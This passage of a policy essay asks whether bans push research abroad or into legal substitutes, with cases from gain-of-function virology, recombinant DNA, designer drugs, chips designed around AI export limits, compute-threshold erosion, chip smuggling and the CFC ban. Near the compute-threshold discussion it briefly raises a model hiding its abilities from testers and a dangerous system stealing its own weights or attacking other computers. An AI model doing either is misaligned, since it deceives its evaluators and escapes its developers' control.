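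The NIH gave a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit in New York, which passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan Institute of Virology over five years. Scientists in Wuhan used some of the money to build hybrid viruses by putting the spike protein (the part that attaches to cells) of one bat coronavirus onto another. In October 2021 a senior NIH official, Lawrence Tabak, told Congress that mice given one of these hybrids had become sicker than mice given the original virus, and that EcoHealth had failed to report the result promptly.

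But the grant began in June 2014, four months before the pause. The Wuhan team, led by Shi Zhengli, had been collecting bat coronaviruses for about a decade by then and had published a major discovery in 2013. So the partnership was not a response to the pause. At most, the pause led the partners to do more in Wuhan than they had planned.

The pause also applied to federal money spent abroad, so EcoHealth could not escape it by sending the money to China. In 2016 NIH staff asked whether the Wuhan experiments broke the rule. EcoHealth replied that the original bat viruses had never been shown to infect people. The NIH accepted this argument on the condition that the scientists stop if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as its parent. The experiments continued because officials read the definition of restricted research narrowly, and an American laboratory could have made the same argument.

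Ralph Baric's laboratory in North Carolina, the leading American group in the field, did much the same work as the researchers in Wuhan. It had begun building a hybrid coronavirus before the pause, and the NIH reviewed the project and let it continue. Baric published the results in 2015 with Shi as a co-author. This weakens the case that the pause moved research abroad, because one of the experiments most like those in Wuhan stayed in the United States.

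Supporters of the claim can reply that a grant's starting date does not show where scientists chose to do each later experiment. They can add that the pause made American virologists cautious, so some may have left work to Chinese partners without recording why. Both are possible, but nobody has publicly identified a project that the pause stopped in the United States and the Wuhan institute then took over, which would be the most important evidence for the claim.

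The link to the pandemic is a further inference. Tabak told Congress that the viruses studied under the grant were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have become it. Critics reply that the institute may have had other viruses it never disclosed. American intelligence agencies disagree about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident or an infected animal, and most have stated their views with low confidence. Even proof of an accident would not show that the pause caused the experiment, since China was funding its own research.

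In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order ending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. The order also paused such research in the United States until officials wrote a new policy, and told them to find ways to govern work that receives no federal money. It makes it harder for American scientists to pass restricted projects to foreign partners, but it cannot stop foreign governments from funding such research themselves.

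The order also affected research that seems far from the original concern. In July 2025 *Science* reported that the NIH was suspending dozens of studies of pathogens, including some on tuberculosis. Some of that work may stop rather than move abroad, which would be a success only if the work was dangerous.

### Who moved, and was the work less safe?

Scientists did not emigrate in large numbers in any of these fields. Pedersen's move attracted attention partly because it was unusual. Most people who wanted to continue kept their jobs and moved something else, such as an embryo or one part of a joint project. This is much easier than moving a career, and it makes displacement harder to detect from records of where scientists live. An AI researcher could do something similar by renting computers in another country.

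The two fields also differ in how much work could have moved. American stem-cell research lost perhaps half its expected output for about three years, and an unknown but probably modest part of that went abroad. About ten virus projects remained under the pause after the exemptions, so the total would have been small even if all of them had moved. But a single accident in virus research can matter more than the share of work that moves abroad, because it could cause a pandemic.

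Stem-cell research that moved abroad often went to places with more supervision. Britain requires a licence for every project that uses human embryos, while a privately funded American laboratory needed no federal licence. An American who worked with a British partner was therefore probably under closer supervision than one who raised private money and stayed at home. South Korea was a worse destination, where Hwang Woo-suk, whose team had an American collaborator, fabricated two celebrated papers and used eggs from junior members of his laboratory.

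Zhang's patient had less protection than she would have had in Britain, which legalised mitochondrial replacement in 2015. A British clinic needs a special licence and separate approval for each patient. In 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births under this system and were monitoring the children's development. Zhang's team reported that up to about 9% of the mitochondrial DNA in the boy's tested tissues still carried the mutation. He was healthy at seven months, but his parents declined routine testing after that, so doctors may learn little from his case about the long-term risks. The main danger came from the lack of a proper trial, since the same scientists would have done the laboratory work in New York either way.

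There is evidence that coronavirus research was done under less safe conditions in Wuhan than in Baric's group. Laboratories use four levels of containment, from 1 for harmless microbes to 4 for the most dangerous. Baric's group built its hybrids at level 3, which requires much stricter protection against airborne infection than level 2. Shi told *Science* in 2020 that her laboratory had done its coronavirus research at levels 2 and 3.

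Cost may have mattered more than the pause. In early 2018, after the pause had ended, EcoHealth, Baric and Shi asked an American defence agency to fund further work on bat coronaviruses, and the agency refused. A draft of the proposal that the campaign group U.S. Right to Know later obtained described work at biosafety level 2 as highly cost-effective. Baric commented in the margin that American researchers would be alarmed to learn of work at that level. Cheaper containment would have been a reason to do the experiments in Wuhan even if the United States had never restricted them.

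## Do researchers switch to methods the law does not name?

People have switched to close legal substitutes in genetics, illegal drugs and chip design, and the new method was sometimes safer than the old one. These switches are the closest real counterpart to building the cyborgs in Tiedemann's novels.

### The rules on recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, usually to put a gene from one species into another. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in some laboratory animals. When Mertz described the plan on a summer course, her instructor feared the bacteria would escape and spread cancer genes, and Mertz gave up the experiment.

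The first substitution came before any official rules. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had seen what happened to Mertz and chose frog DNA because it was much less likely to cause alarm. By October 1973 he, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had copied it in bacteria. Frog DNA was safer than a tumour virus, but their success suggested that bacteria could copy almost any animal gene, including dangerous ones.

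In July 1974, Berg and other leading scientists published a letter asking researchers to stop two kinds of experiment voluntarily. One gave bacteria resistance to antibiotics that they did not already resist. The other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. The letter also urged caution with any animal DNA, since it might contain hidden tumour viruses.

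About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how the work could resume. They recommended matching the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The NIH turned this advice into guidelines in June 1976.

The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (an isolated, maximum-security laboratory), and three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3, which relied on weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Singer (1977) explains in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that experiments with unsorted DNA from primates, including humans, required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. Nobody had yet produced a certified EK3 system, so in practice these experiments needed a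 P4 laboratory, and there were very few.

The guidelines forbade some experiments altogether, such as giving bacteria the gene for botulinum toxin. But they applied to scientists with federal grants, and breaking them was not a crime. Officials expected private companies to comply voluntarily.

### The race to make insulin

Diabetics at the time injected insulin from pigs and cattle. Three groups wanted to make human insulin in bacteria: Howard Goodman's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Walter Gilbert's at Harvard, and Genentech, which Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded in April 1976. Each dealt with the guidelines differently.

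Goodman's laboratory broke the NIH rules in January 1977, when Axel Ullrich, a researcher there, began copying the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified for use. The team discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria for weeks before destroying them. Yi also reports a later suspicion that the team's published experiment, supposedly done with a certified plasmid, had not happened as described. An observer in Boyer's university laboratory wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules."

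Genentech used a different method, in which chemists built the DNA for insulin from ordinary laboratory chemicals and never had to handle human DNA. A gene is a sequence written in four chemical letters, and each group of three specifies one amino acid, the building block of a protein. Scientists already knew the order of the amino acids in insulin, so the chemists could work backwards to a suitable DNA sequence.

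Boyer hired Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura of the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles to do this. They began with somatostatin, a hormone of only 14 amino acids, and announced their success in December 1977. For insulin, which has two chains, they made a separate gene for each, grew the chains in different bacteria and then joined them. Genentech announced the result on 6 September 1978, and American regulators approved the drug in 1982.

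Genentech's method of using synthetic genes faced lighter rules under the NIH guidelines, but was probably not exempt from them. Yi writes that synthetic genes bypassed the guidelines, which seems slightly too strong. According to Singer, the guidelines covered any segments of DNA that scientists joined outside a cell and that could then multiply inside one. A synthetic gene in a plasmid fits that description, though it had the advantage of containing no unknown genes. The guidelines already allowed weaker containment for highly purified fragments without harmful genes, and a gene built letter by letter was purer still.

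The guidelines were only part of the reason for choosing synthesis. Boyer had seen violations derail other projects and did not want to work in a P4 laboratory. But Riggs and Itakura also had scientific reasons to try synthesis, and had already proposed making somatostatin this way in a federal grant application.

Gilbert kept the natural gene and took the experiment abroad. He wanted to make a DNA copy of genetic material from an insulin-producing human tumour, which required P4 containment under the American guidelines. Cambridge, where Harvard is, had halted some of this research in 1976 and then passed an ordinance prohibiting all work at the P4 level. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, says that Gilbert feared the city's rules would delay him. He used contacts from Biogen, which he had helped found, to gain access to Porton Down, Britain's biological warfare research centre.

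Walter Gilbert recalls flying over with "a laboratory in a kit" and working there for a month, in the DNA Learning Center interview *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*. The scientists changed all their clothes, showered on the way in and out, and had gas masks ready in case an alarm went off. They thought they had found the human insulin gene. In *Cloning the human insulin gene, Walter Gilbert*, also from the DNA Learning Center, he explains that back at Harvard they discovered it was the rat gene from their earlier experiments, which had contaminated the glass plates they took with them.

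Gilbert went to Britain, where the rules were more flexible, and did the experiment under tighter containment than he had at home. Singer found that the British guidelines did not specifically prohibit any experiment and that their highest containment level seemed less strict than P4. But their lower levels were somewhat stricter than the American ones, and Porton Down, where Gilbert worked, was far more secure than an ordinary university laboratory. *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (Chira, 1978), an article in Harvard's student newspaper, is therefore partly right that the experiment was possible only in Britain because the rules there were less stringent.

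### Was the synthetic gene safer?

By the standards of the time, the synthetic gene was clearly safer than the natural one because it contained only what the chemists had put there. Scientists mainly feared that a sample of animal or human DNA would include a hidden virus or some other gene nobody had noticed. Riggs later recalled that the controversy also influenced a change in the somatostatin plan. The team attached the hormone to another protein, which kept it inactive until they separated the two in a test tube. They also made the change because the original design had a technical problem.

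The hazard ratio was below 1, but the difference in actual danger was probably tiny because both methods carried so little. Talbot, an NIH official who reviewed the guidelines, wrote that the risks of the research "remain hypothetical", and laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proven generally safe by 1982, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*.

The NIH's criteria probably explain why the substitute was safer. The guidelines set containment requirements according to where the danger was thought to come from, so a scientist who wanted lighter rules had to remove some of that danger. A law that restricts research on some other basis gives no such incentive.

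### Designer drugs

Drug laws traditionally list banned molecules by name. A chemist can change a few atoms to make a new molecule that has a similar effect but is not on the list. Once the government bans the new molecule, the chemist can do it again.

European governments share information about these substances through an early-warning system. By the end of 2024 the European Union Drugs Agency was monitoring more than 1,000 of them. The number first appearing in Europe each year peaked at about 100 in 2014 and 2015, fell to 26 in 2023, and rose to 47 in 2024. These are counts of molecules, not of doses or deaths, so a year with few new drugs could still be very harmful.

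Many governments now ban whole chemical families. Britain did this with the cathinones, a group of stimulants, in April 2010. Within weeks dealers were selling naphyrone, a related stimulant that fell just outside the legal definition, and the government had to ban it separately that July.

China, a major source of synthetic opioids, banned all variants of fentanyl in May 2019. New variants then became rare in Europe, but manufacturers turned to nitazenes, opioids with a different chemical structure. All seven new synthetic opioids that European countries reported in 2024 were nitazenes, and some are stronger than fentanyl. China banned the nitazenes as a family in July 2025. Banning whole families made substitution harder, because manufacturers had to find a different type of molecule instead of adjusting the old one. But it did not make the replacements safer, because the bans defined drugs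 by their chemical structure and not by the effect on breathing that makes them dangerous.

The United Kingdom went further in 2016 and banned the supply of almost any substance that affects the mind, with exceptions such as alcohol, caffeine and medicines. A Home Office review in 2018 found that shops had largely stopped selling these drugs and that use had fallen in the general population. But street dealers took over some of the trade, and use continued among homeless people.

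AI researchers have less reason than drug dealers to switch to methods the law does not name, because dealers are already breaking the law or are willing to do work that is barely legal. A large company that wants to obey the law and keep its customers may be a better comparison.

### Chips built to fit export limits

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of AI chips to China. The first rule covered chips that combined high computing power with the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 reached exactly that speed. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later offered them the H800, a similar version of its newer H100.

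Slower connections between chips slow down a large training run, which divides its work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Engineers can partly make up for slower connections with better software. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and described in its technical report how it arranged the calculations so that the chips spent less time waiting for one another. DeepSeek would have wanted efficient software anyway, but the export rule gave it an extra reason to work on this problem.

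In October 2023 the United States dropped the test of connection speed and relied mainly on computing power. Officials calculate a chip's score by multiplying the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence. The H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a score of about 2,400, less than a sixth of the H100's.

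The second rule therefore forced Nvidia to give up much more performance than the first, which made the H20 a poor substitute for the original H100 in training. But the H20 was still very useful for running finished models for customers, because it has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster. A chip running a finished model often spends more time fetching the model's weights from memory than doing arithmetic.

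Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in late 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit to enable AI in China, she would control it "the very next day." But the government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, about a year after sales began, and it agreed to allow sales again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Some Chinese buyers also obtained smuggled chips, but the A800, H800 and H20 show that a company can legally design around the limits.

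### How efficiency erodes a compute threshold

A compute threshold also loses its effect as algorithms improve, even if nobody is trying to evade it. Estimates of how fast this happens differ widely.

Suppose a certain capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, ten times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. If the computation needed falls by a factor of r each year, it reaches 10²⁵ after this many years:

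t = log 10 / log r

| Yearly improvement | FLOP needed after one year | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.6 years |

The threefold rate that Scher and colleagues cite is close to a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, which compared how much computation models from 2012 to 2023 needed to predict text equally well. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues combined the results of many tests into a single scale of ability and found a faster rate, around sixfold. Scher's team, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested in the same month that the rate might be as high as 60-fold.

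The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. When a company trains a model on worked solutions or rewards it for correct answers, the model's test scores may improve much more than its ability to predict the next word. Scores on a broad set of tests therefore capture improvements that the older method misses.

The 60-fold figure is for catching up, since it compares the first model to reach a given score with later models that match it using less computation. The later developers know that the goal is possible and can often train on answers written by a larger model. The smaller model's total excludes the computation used for the larger one. Developers may also prepare their models for popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

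Which rate applies depends on what the ban still allows. If companies could still use today's best models to teach smaller ones, the small models could keep improving rapidly until they were about as good as the models that taught them. Reaching a new level of ability with less than 10²⁵ FLOP would be harder, because there would be no larger model to learn from. In that case the threefold or sixfold rate seems a better guide, and even those may be too high if companies cannot test their ideas in large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found in 2025 that some of the most important past improvements saved far more computation in large models than in small ones.

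Companies could also get around a limit on training more directly, by letting a finished model work for longer on each question. They have improved results this way since 2024. The extra computation happens when the model runs, so it does not count toward a training threshold. A company that could not train a larger model would have a strong reason to spend more on this instead.

A fixed threshold therefore delays a dangerous capability for longer the further it is set below the compute that capability needs today. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, each factor of ten adds about 15 months. For a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today, a threshold of 10²⁴ would hold for about 30 months, compared with 15 for a threshold of 10²⁵, but it would also restrict many more models.

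### Computers made of brain tissue

The most literal version of Tiedemann's cyborgs would be a computer built with living brain cells to avoid a limit on AI chips. A threshold set in FLOP would not cover it, because there is no agreed way to convert neurons' activity into computer operations.

Small computers that use living neurons already exist. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that about 800,000 human and mouse neurons on a chip had learned to play a simple version of the video game Pong. In 2025 it began selling a computer that contains human neurons. FinalSpark, a Swiss company, rents remote access to small clumps of human brain tissue. But 800,000 neurons is about a hundred-thousandth of the number in a human brain, and nobody has shown that such a system can do anything close to what a modern language model does.

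There is no evidence that limits on AI have pushed researchers towards this work. Its supporters say they want to save energy, test drugs and study how neurons learn. Neuralink, which implants devices that connect the brain to a computer, is closer to the idea of a hybrid. Elon Musk co-founded the company in 2016, long before anyone proposed a compute threshold, and has argued that people may need to merge with AI to keep up with it. Neuralink's first patients were paralysed people who wanted to control computers.

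A strict ban might change this, since investors who could no longer fund large models would look for something else. But living neurons are slow, hard to keep alive and can't be copied like a file. A company that wanted to avoid a limit on computation would almost certainly try better algorithms on ordinary chips first.

### What it would cost to close the gaps

If researchers switch to methods the law does not name, lawmakers can define the banned work more broadly, but they may then ban harmless work too. In 2016 the United Kingdom widened its definition of synthetic cannabinoids, drugs that imitate cannabis, and accidentally covered many compounds that pharmaceutical researchers were using for unrelated purposes. The government did not narrow the definition until 2019. Banning all research into efficient AI training would be a similar mistake on a larger scale, since cheaper training helps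 hospitals and universities as much as it helps the companies that build frontier models.

AI regulators could limit this drawback by following the NIH guidelines, which defined recombinant DNA broadly but required only modest precautions for most experiments. They could require registration for a wide range of projects and prohibit only a few. The draft treaty similarly separates controlled research from banned research, although even monitoring would burden a small university team.

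Scher and colleagues would let members change the treaty's limits after it takes effect, so that members could respond if the limits gradually became less effective. They also expect that by the time the treaty starts, a model trained at the 10²⁴ limit may be much more capable than one trained at that scale today, so negotiators would need to revisit the number before signing.

Lowering a computation threshold every year would restrict harmless projects that need a lot of computation. If regulators lowered a threshold of 10²⁵ operations threefold each year, it would reach 10²⁴ in just over two years and would then cover a protein-design model on the scale of ESM3. If they lowered it 60-fold a year, it would reach that level in about seven months. By then, better methods might let biologists train an equally good model with less computation, but biology models may not improve as fast as language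 models. If regulators lowered the threshold too slowly, for example threefold a year while efficiency improved sixfold, companies could still use the equivalent of twice as much computation each year without crossing it.

Frequent changes also make planning difficult. When Biogen negotiated with Cambridge over a new laboratory in 1980 and 1981, it accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees, but insisted that it should not need new approval every year. Scheffler writes that Biogen came to prefer the city's strict but settled rules to the uncertainty of neighbouring towns. Another company, the Genetics Institute, first looked at Somerville, which had no rules, but gave up because residents opposed it so strongly, and eventually settled in Cambridge. In California, by contrast, firms tended to favour places with lenient rules. An AI regulator could reduce uncertainty by publishing a schedule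 of reductions and departing from it only when new evidence required it.

Banning a dangerous capability would cover every method, including living neurons and techniques nobody has invented yet, without restricting a large but harmless protein model. The British law on mind-altering substances similarly bans them by their effect, and it exempts approved scientific research. Courts and advisers have still had to argue about what it covers. In 2016 the government's drug advisers concluded that "poppers", inhaled chemicals that cause a brief rush, were outside the law because they do not act directly on the brain.

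Testing whether an AI model can disempower humanity would be far harder, because if a test finds no such ability, the testers may have prompted the model poorly or the model may have hidden what it can do. A company might also spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model before learning that the model is illegal.

A compute threshold would work better as a trigger for testing than as the whole definition of the crime. Regulators could set it fairly low, because a harmless model that crossed it would be tested rather than banned. They would also need to test partly trained models, since a dangerous system could steal its own weights or attack other computers before its developers finished it.

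## How much banned technology still reaches buyers?

A buyer can try to get the banned product itself instead of switching to a legal substitute. Nvidia's most powerful chips are the most relevant example for AI, because large training runs need thousands of them and the United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. Smugglers have probably taken several hundred thousand into China anyway.

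### How many AI chips reached China

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly a few thousand, would enter China in 2023, and that larger operations would follow.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, these chips made up about 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a possible range of 1% to 40%. CNAS extrapolated from deals that journalists had uncovered, such as a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. It also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s in total, but CNAS warns that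 this data is probably unreliable.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended the count to the end of 2025. It measures smuggling in H100-equivalents, so a newer, faster chip counts as more than one. The central estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI based it on two models. One gives about 530,000, based on chips that went missing from legitimate supply chains, and the other gives about 700,000, based on the number of dealers in China and how much each one sells.

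China probably got nearly twice as much computing power from legal imports and domestic production as from smuggling. Prosecutors or journalists have publicly alleged that chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s were diverted or are missing. According to Epoch AI, that is about a quarter of China's legitimate supply, which would therefore be roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If smugglers added 660,000, they provided about a third of the total. Their share would be about a fifth at the low end of the estimated range and more than half at the high end. The H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China, added only about 220,000 H100-equivalents before the April 2025 restriction, although Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on it.

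### Why the range is so wide

Nobody knows what share of the smuggling investigators have detected. If 150,000 of the alleged chips did reach China, the true total would be under 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, and 1.5 million at a rate of 10%. Epoch AI uses a median rate of about 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be easier or harder to detect than chip smuggling.

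The known total also depends heavily on two cases, which make up almost 90% of the computing power in the diversion cases that Epoch AI lists. Servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro Computer account for about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and a gap in the records of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, accounts for another 111,000. Neither figure is a count of chips seen in China.

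The Megaspeed figure is particularly uncertain. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inspectors found only about 86,000 at its sites. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that servers often stay in boxes for weeks or months before installation, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but had stopped selling to it after it blocked some inspections. Megaspeed denies shipping chips to China illegally, and the Justice Department is investigating. If all the missing chips were found in storage outside China, the known total would fall to about 170,000.

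Other estimates agree fairly well with Epoch AI's, but they are not independent of it. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. He started from the CNAS estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI took part of its dealer model from the same CNAS work. A mistake by CNAS about how much a typical dealer sells would therefore affect all three estimates.

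There is much less doubt about whether a large trade exists than about its size. Huang had strong reasons to play it down, yet even he conceded to the senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

### What share of the blocked chips got through?

Even an exact count would not give a leakage rate, because that also depends on how many chips China would have bought without the controls. Epoch AI's median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power, which implies a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents. If China would otherwise have owned 20% of this, or 4.4 million, then the controls blocked about 3.2 million and smugglers replaced 21% of them. If it would have owned only 10%, the controls blocked about 1 million and smugglers replaced 66%. (Both calculations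 assume that Chinese factories would have made the same number of chips either way.)

According to Epoch AI, China had about 9% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. An American official could call that a success if the goal was to keep China well behind, but not if it was to stop every dangerous training run. By the method used earlier for the draft treaty, 1% of the smuggled stock, or 6,600 H100-equivalents, could perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, in about 44 days.

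The estimates also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Renting them was generally legal until November 2026, so it was not smuggling, but it gave these companies much of the benefit of chips they could not import.

### The largest prosecutions

The Super Micro case is the largest so far. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the company's co-founder Wally Liaw and two others arranged for a firm in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The indictment alleges that many went on to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of spring 2025. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which said the alleged conduct broke its own rules, according to the Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial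 intelligence* (2026).

Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Another defendant, the broker Willy Sun, pleaded guilty on 12 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The third defendant is still at large. In Taiwan, prosecutors charged nine people in August over a separate shipment of 130 servers, 74 of which they say entered China.

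The second-largest American case by value began in October 2026 with the arrest of Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company. Prosecutors accuse him of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China. He could face more than 20 years in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

In a third case, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Authorities seized over $50 million in chips and cash.

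Prosecutors have tied about $970 million to particular shipments in these three cases. In the Super Micro case, $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, the 660,000 estimated by Epoch AI would have cost nearly $12 billion. If that estimate is roughly right, the $970 million covers about a twelfth of the trade.

Banned technology may still reach buyers partly because enforcement has too little money. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made a profit of about $140 million from three cases reported in the press. The American agency that enforces export controls had an annual enforcement budget of about $55 million, and it also had to police trade with Russia.

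### What American companies may now sell

The black market also depends on what China can buy legally, and the rules have changed repeatedly. When the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling weaker chips to China in 2025, it demanded 15% of the proceeds. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, won Trump's approval for the H200 sales in January 2026, according to the Associated Press. But China itself has restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 chip, and in early 2026 Nvidia still left sales to China out of its revenue forecast.

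An American rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A company using that many chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's prohibited level, in about 39 days, but would need more than a year to reach 10²⁵. The rule can also apply to chips that a foreign data centre already owns if it starts renting them to Chinese customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

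The same rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, also lists the United Arab Emirates. Several of the prosecuted shipments allegedly passed through Southeast Asia when no licence was needed. Honest buyers in these countries now face more paperwork, and smugglers may look for other routes.

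Congress is considering further controls in two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. One idea is to make chips report their location, which could also help inspectors verify a treaty.

### Ozone-destroying chemicals

A ban can have a large black market and still achieve most of its aim. The clearest example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). CFCs were used to cool refrigerators and cars and to make insulating foam, but they damaged the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Rich countries had to stop producing them for most uses by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

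The gap between these deadlines led to smuggling. Millions of American cars had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12, and refilling one was cheaper than converting it to another coolant. Factories in Russia, China and India were still making the chemical. In the mid-1990s, customs officers in Miami reportedly ranked CFCs second only to cocaine among smuggled goods by value. The highest estimates put the illegal trade worldwide at 38,000 tonnes a year, about a fifth of all trade in CFCs at the time.

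Before the treaty took effect, the world used about 1.1 million tonnes of CFCs a year. Even the highest estimate of smuggling was less than 4% of that. Smuggling also shrank as old cars were scrapped and factories closed. Russia shut its plants by the end of 2000, and donor countries helped pay for the closures.

A more serious violation came later. Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, measured air at remote stations around the world and found that from 2012 the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell only about half as fast as before. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators leak CFC-11 for decades, but those leaks could not explain such a large increase, so somebody must have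 been making it again.

Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used stations in South Korea and Japan to locate the source of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions. When the wind blew from eastern China, the air carried unusually high concentrations of CFC-11. Working backwards through weather models, they estimated that emissions from the region were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. In 2018, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had reported that 18 Chinese companies admitted using CFC-11 to make foam because it was cheaper than the alternatives.

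China stepped up inspections, and CFC-11 emissions fell quickly. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their 2008–2012 level. A companion study led by Sunyoung Park found that emissions from eastern China had fallen back too.

Factories illegally produced more CFC-11 than was emitted, because most of it stayed in the foam. A United Nations panel estimated that they had probably made 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year, between a tenth and a fifth of peak world production. Some of the CFC-11 still in the foam will escape as buildings are demolished. The ban still prevented most of the damage, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

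Supporters of an AI treaty can take some encouragement from this, but three of the protocol's advantages would be hard to copy. Manufacturers had affordable substitutes for most uses of CFCs, but nobody has a harmless substitute for superintelligence that would be as valuable. A small leak also does little harm to the ozone layer, because the damage depends on the total quantity. Finally, scientists discovered the cheating by sampling the air in neighbouring countries, without anyone's permission, whereas a secret training run releases no chemical that drifts across a border.

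### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data at the end of March 2023. It objected that the company had no legal basis for collecting so much personal information and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. It restored access four weeks later, after making changes.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared the change in Italian output after the block with the change elsewhere over the same days, so that anything affecting all of Europe would cancel out.

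Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. To check whether people were bypassing the block, Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at Google searches and at use of Tor, a free network that hides a user's location. They compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries whose earlier figures had closely matched Italy's. Interest in tools for bypassing censorship rose significantly. They concluded that users had adapted within days but lost working time doing so.

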